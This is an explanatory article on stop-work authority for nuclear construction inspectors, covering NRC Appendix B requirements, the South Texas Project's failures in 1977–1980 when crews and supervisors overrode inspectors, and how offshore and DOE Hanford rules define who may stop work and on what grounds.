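# Stop-work authority for inspectors and safety staff, and how to audit it

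## What stop-work authority is and who can hold it

Stop-work authority is the power to halt work in progress, or refuse to let it proceed, without permission from the people who do or manage it. Organisations give it to inspectors, quality staff and safety staff, whose job is to find unsafe or out-of-specification work before it becomes hard to undo. The longest record of it comes from nuclear power plant construction. Software companies and AI developers face a similar question when they decide who may block a release or halt a model's training.

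A concrete pour illustrates how stop-work authority works. Suppose a crew at a nuclear site has finished the formwork and steel reinforcement for a wall that the plant relies on in an accident. Trucks are waiting with concrete that will begin to set within a few hours. An inspector compares the steel with the drawing and finds several bars out of position. Once the concrete covers them, correcting the fault will require breaking the wall open. The foreman wants to pour because sending the trucks away would waste the concrete and delay the project by a day.

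The inspector works in quality control (QC), which inspects and tests the physical work. QC is one part of quality assurance (QA), the wider set of planned actions, audits included, that give confidence that a structure or system will perform as required. Like many inspectors on such sites, this one is employed by a contractor, and the contractor answers to the licensee, the company that holds the permit to build or run the plant. (The regulations of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC, define a licensee as anyone authorised to conduct activities under one of its licences, and count a construction permit as a licence.)

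If the inspector stops the pour, he or she writes a nonconformance report, which records that an item or activity does not meet its requirements and stays open until someone settles the matter. Someone also has to make the restart decision, which is whether work may resume and on what conditions. If a manager tells the crew to ignore the inspector and pour, that is an override.

### Four powers that are easy to confuse

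Several different powers could be in play at that wall, and "stop-work authority" is a loose name for all of them.

A labourer who thinks a scaffold is about to give way may refuse to climb it. This right to refuse dangerous work protects the person who uses it and covers only their own labour, so the foreman can leave the labourer on the ground and carry on pouring concrete from the other side. The right also doesn't apply to misplaced steel that endangers nobody on the site that day.

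The inspector can order the crew to stop a concrete pour despite being in no danger and doing none of the work. This power over other people's work is stop-work authority in the strict sense. Its weakness is that the holder has to act, since the pour goes ahead if the inspector says nothing.

A hold point is a set stage beyond which work may not continue until a named person has inspected and signed. If the reinforcement check is a hold point, the inspector can delay the concrete pour by withholding the signature, without ordering anyone to stop. This is probably easier than shouting "stop" in front of an impatient crew. But a hold point works only at a stage chosen in advance. If the formwork starts to bulge halfway through the pour, the inspector has already signed, and only the authority to stop work in progress will help.

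Last, the inspector may only have the right to advise or escalate, which means telling the foreman that the pour should wait or calling a manager who can order a stop. The crew may keep pouring until the manager decides. This may be good enough for a fault that can be fixed later, but not for one in steel that the concrete will cover. A job description that only lets an inspector "recommend" a stop gives the inspector no stop-work authority.

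### What Criterion I of Appendix B requires

In the United States, the rules on who checks nuclear construction, and with what authority, start with Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal regulations on reactor licensing. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published Appendix B in June 1970. It has eighteen criteria for a QA programme, and Criterion I, "Organization", covers authority. The text refers to the "applicant", but a footnote extends the criteria to companies that already hold a licence.

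Criterion I requires the applicant to set out clearly in writing the authority and duties of everyone whose work affects the plant's safety-related functions. This includes both the crew that ties the steel and the inspector who checks it, so the boundary between their roles should be written down before they meet on site.

Most of the argument depends on the next requirement, that people who perform QA functions have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify quality problems, "initiate, recommend, or provide solutions", and verify that someone has carried the solutions out. Their authority therefore has to be sufficient for those tasks. Our inspector can find the misplaced bars, propose that the crew re-tie them, and check that it has. The requirement leaves open whether the trucks must wait in the meantime. One can argue that they must, since nobody can verify a repair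 to steel that is already under concrete. A company could answer that a telephone line to a senior manager satisfies the same wording.

QA staff get their independence through the reporting line. They must report to a level of management that gives them the authority and freedom they need, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". In practice, an inspector should not take instructions from the manager who has promised to finish the work by a deadline.

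The quality assurance criteria were unclear from the start about how independent an inspector must be from the crew. In May 1971 the QA manager of GPU Service Corporation, part of a utility group, raised the problem in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, now in the rulemaking file *Quality Assurance Criteria for Fuel Reprocessing Plants* (1971). Criterion I, as quoted in the letter, required the person checking the work to be "independent of the individual or group directly responsible for performing the specific activity". Criterion X, on inspection, required only that inspectors be individuals other than those who had done the work. Criterion X therefore seemed to let a welding foreman accept a weld made by the foreman's own crew, while Criterion I seemed to forbid it. The present text of Criterion I mentions cost and schedule, which the passage in the letter did not, and omits the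 sentence about independent groups. Criterion X still requires only a different individual.

The regulator's guidance is stricter here than the regulation's text. The NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Description* (2015), the chapter of its Standard Review Plan that staff use to judge new applicants' QA programmes, calls for one of two arrangements. Either the verifier sits in the QA organisation and has no direct responsibility for the work, or the verifier has QA training and is independent of the organisation responsible for the task. A foreman who checks their own crew's welds meets neither condition. The chapter also calls for the manager in charge of QA to rank at least as high as the highest line manager directly responsible for the work, which matters when departments disagree about a stop.

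Criterion I does not prescribe the rest of the organisation chart, but it requires that whoever is responsible for QA at a given location have "direct access" to the levels of management needed to do the job. This access guarantees that management will hear their concerns, so it is closer to a right to escalate than to an authority to stop work.

Delegation means that an organisation gives a named person or role a power it holds, while remaining responsible for how that person uses it. An applicant may delegate all or part of the work of its QA programme to contractors, agents or consultants, but it "shall retain responsibility". NQA-1, the industry's QA standard, has the same rule, and a comparison of its editions by EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, shows that the wording has not changed between editions. An inspector employed by a contractor can therefore hold stop-work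 authority, but the licensee remains responsible for the inspection. When a licensee has delegated QA work, NRC inspectors should also review the delegate's documents, according to their inspection procedure.

The history behind this insistence includes a study, requested by Congress, in which the NRC examined why some plants had serious quality problems during construction. According to the NRC's summary page *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, the NRC found that the root cause was the failure or inability of some utilities' managements to control their projects. It also faulted its own past licensing and inspection for not screening out applicants who could not manage such a project.

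### Where the power to stop comes from

Criterion I uses the verbs identify, initiate, recommend, provide and verify, but does not mention stopping work. The closest provision in Appendix B is Criterion X, which allows work to be blocked at chosen stages. Where a job requires mandatory hold points, work may not continue past them without the consent of the applicant's representative, and the job's documents must show where they are. US rules for offshore oil and gas work and for Energy Department sites do mention stopping work.

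A nuclear inspector's explicit power to stop work comes from the company's own quality assurance (QA) programme. For example, Detroit Edison wrote its *Fermi 3 Quality Assurance Program Description* (2014) for a proposed reactor in Michigan. Its section on the licence-application stage says that QA and inspection personnel "have the authority, and the responsibility, to stop work in progress" if the work departs from approved procedures or may jeopardise safety or the integrity of a structure, system or component. This authority also covers suppliers' off-site work.

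The drafting is better than it first appears. It gives the power to stop work to the inspectors themselves, not only to their manager. It also makes stopping work a responsibility, so an inspector who sees the bars out of place and keeps quiet has failed in a duty. The phrase "may be jeopardized" means that the inspector need not prove the wall would fail.

The clause also has gaps. It covers work "in progress", so a foreman could argue that it does not apply to a pour that has not begun. (A hold point would close that gap.) It also does not specify who decides whether work can restart. Elsewhere in the same section, Detroit Edison gives its director of quality management less authority than the inspectors. The director "may make recommendations" to management and, if a disagreement with the project organisation persists, must take it to the chief nuclear officer, whose decision is final.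 The clause does not specify whether a stop stays in force while the chief nuclear officer decides. The director also reports to two senior vice presidents, the chief nuclear officer and the one whose organisation is building the plant. The programme describes the director as sufficiently independent of the project's other priorities, but an organisation chart cannot show whether that independence would hold on the day of a pour.

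In its 2015 review chapter, the NRC expects an applicant to assign the authority "to stop unsatisfactory work", and to control further use of nonconforming items, in such a way that cost and schedule do not override safety. It also expects a procedure for resolving disputes between QA staff and other departments. The chapter states that it is guidance and that compliance is not required, but an applicant who departs from it must identify the difference and show that the alternative also meets the regulations. The company therefore creates the stop-work authority, and the NRC looks for it when reviewing the QA programme. Once the NRC has accepted the programme, the clause is more than an internal company rule, because licensees must implement their QA programmes and control changes to them.

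The distinction may soon matter more. In July 2026 the NRC published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would add an Appendix T as a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes Appendix B as a mainstay, but notes concerns about how well it fits modern practice. Only applicants repeating a design that has already been built and operated could use Appendix T. They would have to establish "levels of authority" for those who manage, perform and assess QA work, and give independent assessment teams enough authority and freedom from line management. The proposed appendix does not mention stopping work, hold points, or independence from cost and schedule. Applicants would still have to choose an industry standard such as NQA-1 and get the NRC's approval for their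 programmes, so stop-work clauses could well survive in company documents, but with less support in the regulation. As of 1 September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

### Six conditions for the authority to be real

Even if a written programme grants stop-work authority, an inspector on site has it in practice only if six conditions are met. These conditions are a working summary, not an established standard, and no regulator has adopted them in this form.

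1. The organisation has put the power in writing, and the document names the roles that hold it and the work it covers.
2. Working procedures spell it out. The Fermi 3 programme is a top-level policy document that leaves detailed responsibilities to other documents, and a crew on a pour works from those. The pour procedure should tell the inspector how to call a stop and the foreman what to do on hearing one.
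3. The holder knows about it. An inspector who has to look up whether a stop is allowed will probably look it up after the pour.
4. The holder can use it without permission. Some company programmes have let staff at any level originate a stop-work order but reserved its execution to a manager or someone higher. Under such a rule our inspector has a right to ask.
5. Supervisors uphold it. The inspector's own supervisor backs the stop while the facts are in doubt, and anyone who overrides it has the standing to do so and gives reasons on the record.
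6. The people doing the work obey it. The crew stops when the inspector says so and argues afterwards.

Any of the six conditions can fail on its own, and a single failure may be enough to let the concrete pour go ahead. An auditor can check the first two at a desk. The other four depend on what people know and how they behave when stopping work is expensive. Stop-work authority failed under that kind of pressure at the South Texas nuclear project in the late 1970s.

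## How stop-work authority failed at the South Texas nuclear project

Houston Lighting and Power received permits in December 1975 to build two reactors in Matagorda County, Texas, and work on the South Texas Project began the next year. As licensee, the company was responsible to the NRC for everything that happened on the site. It hired one contractor, Brown and Root, to design and build the plant and to supply most of the QA and QC staff. An inspector who told a Brown and Root crew to stop therefore usually worked for Brown and Root too, and reported to a Brown and Root supervisor.

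The inspectors had some protection on paper. Under the project's safety analysis report, quoted in a notice of violation (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980), Brown and Root's QA managers were to report to a level above production and independent of its pressures. The licensee, Houston Lighting and Power, was supposed to audit its contractor's site construction procedures every year under its own plan, but it did not do so in 1977, 1978 or 1979. In the *Order to Show Cause (Effective Immediately)*, issued with the notice on 30 April 1980, the commission's head of inspection and enforcement, Victor Stello, attributed the project's problems to Brown and Root's weak control of safety-related work and the licensee's lack of detailed involvement in it.

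### Why the early investigations found so little

The NRC's regional office in Arlington, Texas, began receiving complaints about the site in 1977. That July its investigators interviewed ten QC inspectors about a claim that inspectors faced threats if they found faults in concrete work. Six of the ten reported some harassment, but none said it had led them to overlook a fault. There had been at least one fight. According to *The Operations of B&R's Site QA/QC Program and Allegations of Harassment*, the 1981 testimony of Warnick, Singleton and Wilson for the licensee, a foreman grabbed an inspector by the shirt on 30 June 1977 and shoved him into a section of reinforcing steel. Brown and Root fired the foreman.

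Complaints continued over the next two years, and investigators confirmed few of them. In May 1978 they looked into claims that someone was falsifying records of Cadwelds, which are splices that join reinforcing bars inside a metal-filled sleeve, and that inspectors were under pressure to violate inspection procedures. They found no falsified records and no "undue" pressure. One QC supervisor told them that higher authority had sometimes overruled his holds, but he called this management's prerogative and said construction pressure had nothing to do with it. The matter apparently went no further. An investigation in September 1979 confirmed four of ten allegations, including that someone had told a QC inspector to disregard a stop-work notice.

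By November 1979 the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had carried out about eleven investigations into some 53 allegations and had substantiated 14 or 15 of them. NRC staff explained the low count in *Briefing on Investigation of QA-QC Problems at South Texas Nuclear Project* (1980), the transcript of a closed meeting with the commissioners on 15 April. The regional investigators had no authority to take sworn statements, and one person who had talked to them later told a different story under oath. They had also dealt with specific problems as they came up and had not broadened the inquiry, according to Karl Seyfrit, who ran the regional office.

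These complaints were also hard to prove. An investigator can check whether a weld record is false, but when a supervisor overrules an inspector's decision to hold up a pour, there may be no false record or obvious rule violation, only a disagreement between two employees of the same company. The supervisor interviewed in May 1978 described overrides openly because he saw nothing wrong with them.

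In August 1978, the NRC's regional office reviewed the results of its investigations, saw repeated signs of low morale among QC staff, and called a special meeting with managers from the licensee, Houston Lighting and Power. It told them that the inspectors seemed overworked and that the site was short of its planned QA and QC staffing by about 21 Brown and Root people and two licensee people. The company promised improvements, and later inspections found that it was making some. But Stello told the commissioners in 1980 that he doubted the NRC had given the company any real sense of the problem until the agency's last investigation.

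### What investigation 79-19 found

On 31 October 1979 two inspectors watched a crew pour concrete for a shield wall. The crew had cut its chutes too short, so the concrete was falling about 10 feet when the limit was 42 inches. According to Warnick and colleagues, the inspectors told the foreman twice and then the general foreman, who did nothing until the inspectors threatened to walk off the pour. The next day Charles Singleton, who supervised civil quality control at the site, told them that one warning to a foreman was enough, and that they had stop-work authority if he carried on. Crews had been building at South Texas for about three years by then. The inspectors threatened to leave the pour when they could have stopped it, which suggests that they did not know they had the power or did not expect anyone to obey.

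On 2 November a Brown and Root inspector, speaking also for four colleagues, told the NRC's resident inspector that construction workers were harassing and intimidating QC staff. Stello ordered a special investigation the next day. NRC headquarters directed Investigation 79-19, which ran from 10 November 1979 to 7 February 1980 with a team from four regions. This team could take sworn statements, and it took 24 during 57 formal interviews and about 50 informal ones.

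The findings on harassment and support concerned civil inspectors, who checked work such as concrete and reinforcing steel, because little other work was under way. Fifteen of the 24 civil inspectors the team interviewed swore that their supervisors had not backed them in confrontations with construction staff. The construction staff involved admitted, also in sworn statements, that they had ignored or bypassed an inspector's directive to stop, carried on working, and then gone to the inspector's supervisor to have the directive reversed. Without these admissions, the inspectors' complaints might have shown only that they resented it when a supervisor disagreed with them.

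That admission is the best evidence in the case, because the people who made it were describing their own misconduct. It also shows how the authority failed. The crew understood the inspector's order but could keep working, because construction staff could get the order reversed afterwards. The disputed work might be finished before the supervisor ruled.

Sometimes construction supervisors ignored the inspector's supervisor too. One inspector refused to sign for deficient Cadwelds and wrote a nonconformance report, because the worker had not requalified as the specification required. The construction supervisor read the specification differently. He admitted ignoring the inspector, the inspector's supervisor and the report, and ordering his men to keep splicing. In the same notice, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited the licensee for letting five splicers continue without requalifying.

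In other cases, the inspectors' own supervisors failed to back them. Before a concrete pour on 27 April 1979, inspectors told their supervisor that a construction joint in the Unit 2 containment wall was dirty. Construction's top site managers were standing by, and there was little time left to order the concrete. The supervisor overrode the inspectors, chose the remedy that would delay the schedule the least, and signed the papers. During the pour, a foreman saw a can float to the surface of the concrete.

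Repeated overrides made inspectors less willing to hold up work. The NRC found a continuing trend of civil inspectors signing the documents that let construction proceed, even when the work had not fully met requirements, because signing was easier than a confrontation. One inspector admitted signing off a minor Cadweld fault because he expected his supervisors to side with construction. A log of stops and disputes would not have captured this, since he signed without raising an objection.

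Fear also contributed to the failure. The team confirmed three physical threats against inspectors. The construction supervisors who had made them said they had lost their tempers and meant no harm. Five inspectors swore that a senior QA/QC manager had warned them not to talk to the NRC.

On 4 January 1980, while the investigators were still at work, Brown and Root's project QA manager gave a lecture to the site's QA and QC staff and to construction supervisors. He repeatedly stressed that the QA/QC organisation was responsible for minimising cost and keeping to the schedule. He also emphasised that supervisors could question, challenge and reverse an inspector's decisions. Brown and Root taped the lecture for further use and handed out printed copies. Although a company may reasonably let a supervisor correct an inspector's mistake, the manager responsible for QA was telling construction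 supervisors that they could get around an inspector.

### Whether the overrides did any harm

The investigators found nothing of major safety significance related to these findings. According to the notice, the potential for future problems was great unless the company took corrective action.

The commissioners argued over this result at their April meeting. The chairman, John Ahearne, asked how the concrete could be acceptable when the QA programme looked "terrible". He suggested that the problems that the harassed inspectors failed to raise might have had no bearing on safety, or that some inspectors might not have been competent enough to raise real ones. Stello thought the site might be doing good work despite its difficulties. He said its concrete did not look like the concrete at Marble Hill, a troubled reactor project in Indiana. Seyfrit pointed out that the team had done about 1,100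 hours of inspection in three months, and guessed that it had found violations at an hourly rate not much different from that of routine inspections. Commissioner Joseph Hendrie said not much of this surprised him on a site with 3,000 construction workers.

These doubts are fair, since nobody traced a dangerous defect to an override. But the finding covered only the allegations the team had pursued. In its order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that the QA/QC programme had failed to stop poor concreting practices from recurring, and that these had at times left voids in structural concrete. It said that production pressure, harassment and intimidation "may have contributed", along with unclear procedures and poorly trained staff. The team also had serious questions about the compacted soil under some buildings, which Stello called a QA breakdown, though one unrelated to the inspectors'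 complaints.

Robert Shewmaker, who briefed the commissioners on the team's work, told them that the people interviewed had basically said they always brought everything up. But at least one inspector had sworn that he signed off a fault to avoid a fight he expected to lose. If inspectors had begun to let small faults through, nobody could be sure that they would refuse to sign off a large one. The sound concrete showed that the crews had mostly built well so far, but inspectors might still have been unable to stop them when they built badly.

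### The order of 30 April 1980

The NRC proposed a civil penalty of $100,000, the first that Houston Lighting and Power had faced over the project. The NRC had calculated $372,000, based on 123 days of continuous noncompliance at $3,000 a day plus $3,000 for a separate welding violation, but the law at the time capped penalties at $25,000 for any thirty-day period.

The order probably mattered more to the company than the money. It required Houston Lighting and Power to show why safety-related construction should not stop after 90 days and stay stopped until the company completed ten items and reported on them under oath. Complex concrete work had been halted since December, and safety-related welding had stopped in April.

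Item 1 called for an independent consultant to review how the licensee managed QA. The review had to consider several other ways of organising the work, including having Brown and Root's inspectors report to the licensee while remaining Brown and Root employees. Texas Utilities had already done this at Comanche Peak, where Brown and Root was also the builder. Seyfrit was not convinced that this arrangement would make inspectors more independent, since Houston Lighting and Power wanted the plant built quickly too. Item 4 required the company to withdraw the printed version of the January lecture, destroy or revise the tape, and hold new seminars.

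Item 5 required the licensee to "define more clearly" its stop-work authority, temporary or otherwise, including its "implementation". This wording implies that the problem was a lack of definition, but the construction staff who had kept working despite an inspector's directive had not claimed that the directive was unclear. The NRC could have read "implementation" more strictly, as requiring the company to show that staff would obey a stop-work order.

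### How the NRC closed item 5

The agency accepted less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) recorded in its inspection report for October 1980 that the resident inspector had reviewed and closed item 5.

The resident inspector found that the licensee's and contractor's manuals both authorised and required people to stop work, but the lower-level, day-to-day procedures did not adequately describe how a QC inspector could do so. Investigation 79-19 had also found a letter in which Brown and Root's management stated that inspectors had the authority. Not all inspectors knew of the letter, so some had been unaware that they could stop a concrete pour.

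This was a real fault, and better procedures were a sensible response. Brown and Root issued a new stop-work procedure on 15 August 1980. The licensee's QA plan, Brown and Root's QA manual and the procedure for concrete work also had provisions on stopping work. The resident inspector checked that these documents included what the licensee had promised, concluded that the concern was "largely the result of inadequate procedures", and closed the item on that basis.

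Houston Lighting & Power's *Commitments Made at the Public Meeting* (1980), a list the company sent to the NRC in September, also includes a promise to emphasise inspectors' stop-work authority when training project staff. The company marked this promise complete, citing as evidence that Brown and Root had issued the procedure. The resident inspector did record that training had taken place, on the same day the procedure came out. Neither entry shows what the inspectors understood afterwards.

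To judge whether the new procedures had been implemented, the resident inspector relied on the dates they took effect and on Brown and Root's log of stop-work notices. The log listed 25 occasions between 1 January 1976 and 11 September 1980 when the licensee or the contractor ordered work to stop. That is about one every ten weeks, at a site where the number of QC inspectors grew from about 15 in late 1976 to about 125 in 1979. The resident inspector took the log as proof that work had stopped when someone recognised a "generic" problem, one that went beyond a single piece of work.

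The log does prove that, but item 5 arose from a different problem. The log records decisions by companies and does not show that an inspector beside a pour could halt it. If an inspector called a stop and a supervisor reversed it ten minutes later, the stop would probably never have become a formal notice. A log of this kind can therefore look good even when supervisors overrule inspectors every time. Even a formal notice did not guarantee obedience, as the 1979 instruction to disregard one had shown.

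The resident inspector's example has the same weakness, because management stopped the work after the fault had occurred. The licensee found voids in the Unit 1 containment wall because the NRC had raised concerns about voids elsewhere in the building. The concrete had already set when safety-related concrete work stopped on 25 June 1979. Work resumed in full on 10 September.

Later events also cast doubt on the decision to restart work. On 31 August 1979 Houston Lighting and Power wrote to the NRC that it had improved planning, lighting, staffing and training for all concrete work. On 20 November an NRC inspector saw a crew using improper technique to vibrate air pockets out of wet concrete under inadequate lighting. On 7 December last-minute construction work helped to delay a pour from 7 a.m. until about 11 and put the inspectors under pressure to accept the conditions quickly. They recorded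 the reinforcing steel as properly installed, but when the pour was about a third complete, the NRC checked ten vertical tie bars and found three unwired.

### Whether new procedures could cure ignored directives

A written procedure can help in a dispute, because an inspector who knows the rule is more likely to use it and a foreman who had the same training cannot easily say he didn't know it. Houston Lighting and Power could also point out that item 5 was one of ten. The new seminars under item 4 and the management reforms under item 1 dealt more directly with supervisors who failed to back their inspectors, and the resident inspector left item 1 open in October.

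The procedures addressed ignorance of the rules, but the sworn statements had described people who defied inspectors, such as the construction supervisor who ignored an inspector, a supervisor and a nonconformance report. To find out whether such people would now obey, the NRC needed to know what happened when an inspector ordered work to stop. Its October report describes no case of an individual inspector stopping work under the new procedure, or of a supervisor upholding such a stop.

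Most of the report's evidence about attitudes is discouraging. On 25 September 1980, six weeks after the stop-work procedure came out, the resident inspector interviewed 31 Brown and Root QC inspectors. At least five described a meeting with construction staff at which someone had advocated signing off inspections on a craftsman's word if the inspector knew the craftsman to be reliable. This would have removed the inspection, and with it any occasion to stop the work. The resident inspector asked the licensee to look into the claim and retract any such statement, and recorded the matter as unresolved. The report does not record whether the 31 knew they could stop a pour, or whether they believed a supervisor would support them if they did, though these were the obvious questions to ask before closing item 5.

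A small pour the next month raised similar doubts. On 27 October Brown and Root issued a nonconformance report because a subcontractor had not been taking cement samples for testing at the place the specification required. Design engineers appeared to have waived the requirement informally in about 1977, which the procedures did not allow. The resident inspector asked whether concrete work would stop. A crew placed six cubic yards of concrete on the morning of 28 October, before the nonconformance report was resolved. Nobody put hold tags on the cement bins until late that evening. A temporary waiver followed the next day.

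The amount of concrete was small, and nothing in the report suggests that it was bad. The nonconformance procedure was also partly to blame, since it was less than two weeks old and the company had to correct it a few days later. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited the episode as a violation and listed it among several that did not appear to show a proper attitude to quality control. In another of these episodes, in July, work on safety-related concrete continued even after the resident inspector pointed out that nobody could trace the origin of some embedded parts. After a federal inspector's objection failed to hold up a pour, the contractor's QC inspectors had reason to doubt that theirs would.

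### How the contractor and the licensee replied

Houston Lighting and Power had begun to act before the order arrived. It hired a consultant to study the working environment, and the consultant found that the pressure on inspectors came mainly from within QA/QC management and that relations between individuals in construction and QA/QC were sound. Shewmaker told the commissioners that this was about 180 degrees from what the team had found. But the two accounts overlap more than he acknowledged, because 15 inspectors had sworn to a lack of support from their own supervisors.

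The licensee, Houston Lighting and Power, also had Bechtel, a large engineering firm, audit its QA programme. Eleven senior auditors worked from March to May 1980 and produced 146 findings. The licensee then removed three layers of off-site QA supervision and moved its QA manager to the site, where the manager reported directly to an executive vice president. It also set up its own QC group to compare its inspection results with Brown and Root's. These changes gave the licensee a better chance of noticing when its contractor overrode an inspector.

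In the 1981 licensing hearing, opponents of the plant alleged a pattern of assaults, threats and firings designed to intimidate inspectors. Thomas Warnick, who had been Brown and Root's QA manager at the site, and Singleton denied it. They knew of two physical confrontations in five years and thousands of inspections, and described both as isolated losses of temper. They attributed much of the inspectors' discontent to pay and status. Inspectors wanted pick-up trucks, radios and the gold-coloured hats that managers wore. They also disliked having engineers answer a nonconformance report with "use-as-is", meaning the crew could leave the work as it was, because they took this to mean they had been wrong to write the report.

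This is a plausible account of part of the trouble, though Warnick and Singleton were defending a programme they had helped to run. They said that supervisors rarely overruled inspectors, and that doing so was "simply part of the Supervisor's job to correct errors". Inspectors surely do make errors, but without a count of the reversals, it is hard to test the claim that they were rare against the sworn statements of 15 inspectors. Their defence also leaves out the construction staff who kept working before any supervisor had decided who was in error.

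Logan Wilson, a QA supervisor for the licensee, gave evidence that may explain how this became normal. After the fight in June 1977, Wilson wanted a strong response from Brown and Root, fearing that intimidated inspectors would put the quality of the work at risk. The contractor held a meeting and told QC and construction supervisors to pass disagreements up the line of command instead of arguing in the field. Warnick and Singleton said that QA/QC managers had given inspectors the same advice. This was a reasonable way to prevent fights, but unless work stops while a disagreement goes up the line, inspectors can only complain, and the crew benefits from any delay in the decision.

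### What happened afterwards

In January 1981 NRC inspectors visited Brown and Root's Houston offices and found that the company had missed a deadline to update its engineers' qualification and training records, which were about 65 per cent complete on the date it had promised to finish them. This was the third inspection in which Brown and Root had not completed corrective or preventive measures as promised, and Seyfrit wrote to the company that this suggested a breakdown in how it carried out its QA programme. The lapse had nothing to do with stop-work authority, but it bore on how far the NRC could rely on the company's new procedures.

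Later in 1981, Houston Lighting and Power replaced Brown and Root with Bechtel as designer and construction manager. South Texas was one of the troubled projects the NRC examined in its 1984 report to Congress. Its two reactors entered commercial operation in 1988 and 1989.

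## How to write a delegation that can be used

Brown and Root's management gave its inspectors stop-work authority in a letter that some of them never saw. Even if an inspector had the letter, a foreman would have asked whether the authority covered this fault, whether the crew had to obey at once, and who could let the concrete pour go on. If the delegation leaves these questions open, the people at the pour will decide them, and most of those people want to keep working.

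Three American texts answer these questions differently. *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the US rules for offshore oil and gas, has one section on stop-work authority (30 CFR 250.1930) and another on "ultimate work authority" (250.1931), the power to make final decisions about operations on a facility. Both sections grew out of the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010, which killed eleven workers on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and started a huge oil spill.

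In 2009 the offshore regulator proposed making companies manage only the four things it blamed for most accidents: hazard analysis, changes to operations, operating procedures and the condition of equipment. According to the final rule notice in the Federal Register (2013), the disaster convinced the regulator that companies needed a comprehensive safety system. The regulator required one in October 2010, and its successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, added the two authorities in April 2013. Both sections still had their 2013 wording in August 2026.

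*Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), a US Energy Department (DOE) rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to contractors at DOE sites. Section 851.20, as worded in July 2026, gives workers a right to stop work but leaves the details, including restart, to each contractor's procedures.

All contractors at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, share one stop-work procedure. DOE's *Stop Work* (2010), the second revision, gives the full steps. The third revision took effect in November 2013 and kept the same three grounds for a stop: danger to people, damage to a facility, and illegal releases to the environment (DOE, *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors*, 2013). It was still current in October 2025, according to *Safety Reference Documents*, a list kept by CPCCo, one of the cleanup contractors.

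### Who holds the power

Offshore, everyone on the facility has stop-work authority, including contractors' employees. Hanford also gives it to every employee, "regardless of employer". This works well for dangers to people, because the first person to notice a fraying sling may be a cleaner, and there may be no time to find an inspector. It works less well for defects that are hard to recognise, because a labourer can't tell that a wall's reinforcing bars are out of position without the drawing. Giving everyone the authority also doesn't make any particular person responsible for looking for problems.

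Named inspectors have the drawing and the training, and an auditor can ask each of them what they would do. But if the only authorised inspector is at another concrete pour, nobody can stop this one. Reserving the power to a manager would probably lead to fewer mistaken stops, since a manager can weigh one fault against the needs of the whole project, but the pour would continue while someone looked for the manager.

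An organisation can divide stop-work authority by the kind of harm. Anyone may stop work that endangers people, and named inspectors, with a named deputy on each shift, may also stop work that is out of specification.

### What triggers a stop

The trigger for stopping work offshore is "imminent risk or danger", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as a condition that one could reasonably expect to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Some commenters on the draft pointed out that most offshore work involves some danger, and asked the bureau to limit stops to risks that were both significant and imminent. The bureau replied in the Federal Register that significance is hard to quantify, and left operators to decide which risks their programmes should address.

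The Energy Department's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations sets two tests for stopping work. Contractors must have procedures that let workers stop a task they reasonably believe poses an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or another serious hazard, if they also believe there is too little time for normal hazard reporting. The paragraph on workers' rights omits the condition about time but requires that any stop be made in a "justifiable and responsible manner". A supervisor who resents a stop could use either condition against the worker, by arguing that there was time to file a report or that the stop was irresponsible.

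Neither trigger covers the misplaced bars in the wall, which put nobody on site in immediate danger. A company that copies a worker-safety clause into its QA programme will leave its inspectors unable to stop work over the faults they are there to find. The inspectors' trigger has to cover departures from drawings and approved procedures, as Detroit Edison's clause does.

The 2010 Hanford procedure is much broader and lets employees stop work just to clarify instructions or propose additional controls. This makes stops routine, which should make the next one easier to call, but crews may come to hear "stop" as "I have a question". Jefferson Lab, a DOE physics laboratory, addresses this by distinguishing suspended work from stopped work.

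The drafter also has to decide how sure the person must be. DOE's *Plateau Remediation Contract*, in a clause agreed in 2009, tells Hanford employees to stop work when "convinced" that a dangerous condition exists, while the site procedure uses "believes". To see how much this matters, suppose that stopping a pour costs $20,000 in wasted concrete and lost time, whether or not the inspector is right, and that breaking open a finished wall to correct the steel costs $1 million (both figures are invented). The stop is worth its cost when the probability that the steel is wrong is above 2 per cent ($20,000 ÷ $1,000,000).

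An inspector who stopped pours at exactly that level of doubt would be wrong 49 times out of 50, and the company would still break even. Waiting to be convinced would let many expensive faults through. The calculation leaves out how repeated false alarms wear on a crew's patience, and a two-minute check with a tape measure will often settle the doubt and cost less than a stop. Still, it supports allowing inspectors to stop work on reasonable belief and not treating a mistaken stop as misconduct.

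### How far a stop reaches, and how to stop safely

A stop can cover one task or a whole site. *Hanford Management Wants to Stop 'Negative Trend' on CH2M Worker Contamination* (Barber, 2019) describes a narrow stop, in which the Department of Energy (DOE) ordered a contractor to stop work only in the radiologically contaminated areas of one building. The 2012 edition of DOE's rule likewise required construction contractors to stop work "in the affected area" when they could not correct a hazard immediately (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012).

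A much wider stop came in July 2016, when a council of Hanford unions halted all work in the tank farms, where underground tanks hold radioactive waste, unless workers breathed supplied air. In a letter quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Union Group Calls Halt to Hanford Tank Work Without Respirators* (2016), the council called this a "standing stop work order". The contractor had said only days earlier that it had no basis for requiring supplied air in every farm at all times. Weapons Complex Monitor's *Work Continues at Hanford Tank Farms Following Stop Work Order* (2016) reported that the contractor honoured the order anyway by requiring the equipment, and that work went on.

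Vapours can drift, so a stop limited to one tank might have protected nobody. But the contractor, which considered the precaution unnecessary, had to pay for it across the whole area. For quality faults, a sensible default is to stop the disputed work, anything that would hide it, and work in any other place where the same fault is likely. For example, if a crew misread a drawing, the wall it tied yesterday may have the same fault.

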